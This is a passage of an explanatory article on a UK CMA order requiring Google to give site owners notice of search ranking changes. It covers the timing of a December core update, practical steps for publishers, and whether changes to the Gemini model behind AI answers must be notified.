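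Fifteen business days from the notice end on 15 December, so Google can give the shorter period and still release the update this month. Thirty business days would run until 8 January 2027, allowing for UK bank holidays. The schedule therefore suggests that Google regards a core update as a change publishers can't address with a specific step. If Google releases the update before 17 December, the order won't yet be in force and the notice will have been voluntary.

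Google tells owners that most sites don't need to worry about core updates and may not even notice them. Still, an owner can use the notice in several ways:

- Save the site's figures for clicks and average position before the update starts, to have something to compare with later.
- Finish or postpone a redesign, so that a change in traffic has fewer possible causes.
- Check that important pages answer detailed questions. A walking site might have a good page on Lake District walks that never mentions which of them suit a pushchair in winter.
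- Rely on Search Console rather than personal searches, because personalised results may differ from what other people see.

The missing date makes this harder, because an online shop can't stop changing its website for all of December, which may be its busiest month. Google also didn't indicate which kinds of site might gain or lose. The notice may still satisfy the CMA, which only expects a notice to state the objective of a change to ranking criteria.

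### Notice of changes to the AI model

Google hasn't promised the same notice when it changes the model behind its AI answers. The examples on its notice page are changes to policies, technical guidelines and eligibility criteria, and broad ranking updates such as core updates. As of August, the dashboard's ranking list for 2026 contained no model changes. Google isn't known to have told site owners in advance about November's move to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

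The order has no exemption for model changes, so from 17 December, whether Google must give notice of a change will depend on how it affects the links. In its decision, the CMA said Google would probably have had to give 15 business days' notice of BERT, a language model it introduced in 2019 to understand searches better, and of the AI search box it announced in May 2026. By that reasoning, a new Gemini model could require notice if it greatly changed which sites AI answers link to, but a model that only wrote clearer summaries would not.

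The meaning of "explainable" could be disputed. A new model may run different related searches and link to different pages, and Google's engineers may be unable to say why. Google could then argue that the change was significant but not explainable, so the notice rule doesn't cover it. That would be perverse, because publishers would get the least warning of the changes that are hardest to understand. The CMA could reply that, under its notes, Google need only say what is changing and why, and that "a new model, to improve the answers" would be enough.

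The CMA can take this up without waiting for 50 complaints. Its notes allow it to raise a change with Google on its own initiative, even one that Google made before the order took effect, if the change would otherwise have counted as material. It could therefore ask Google about the move to Gemini 4.
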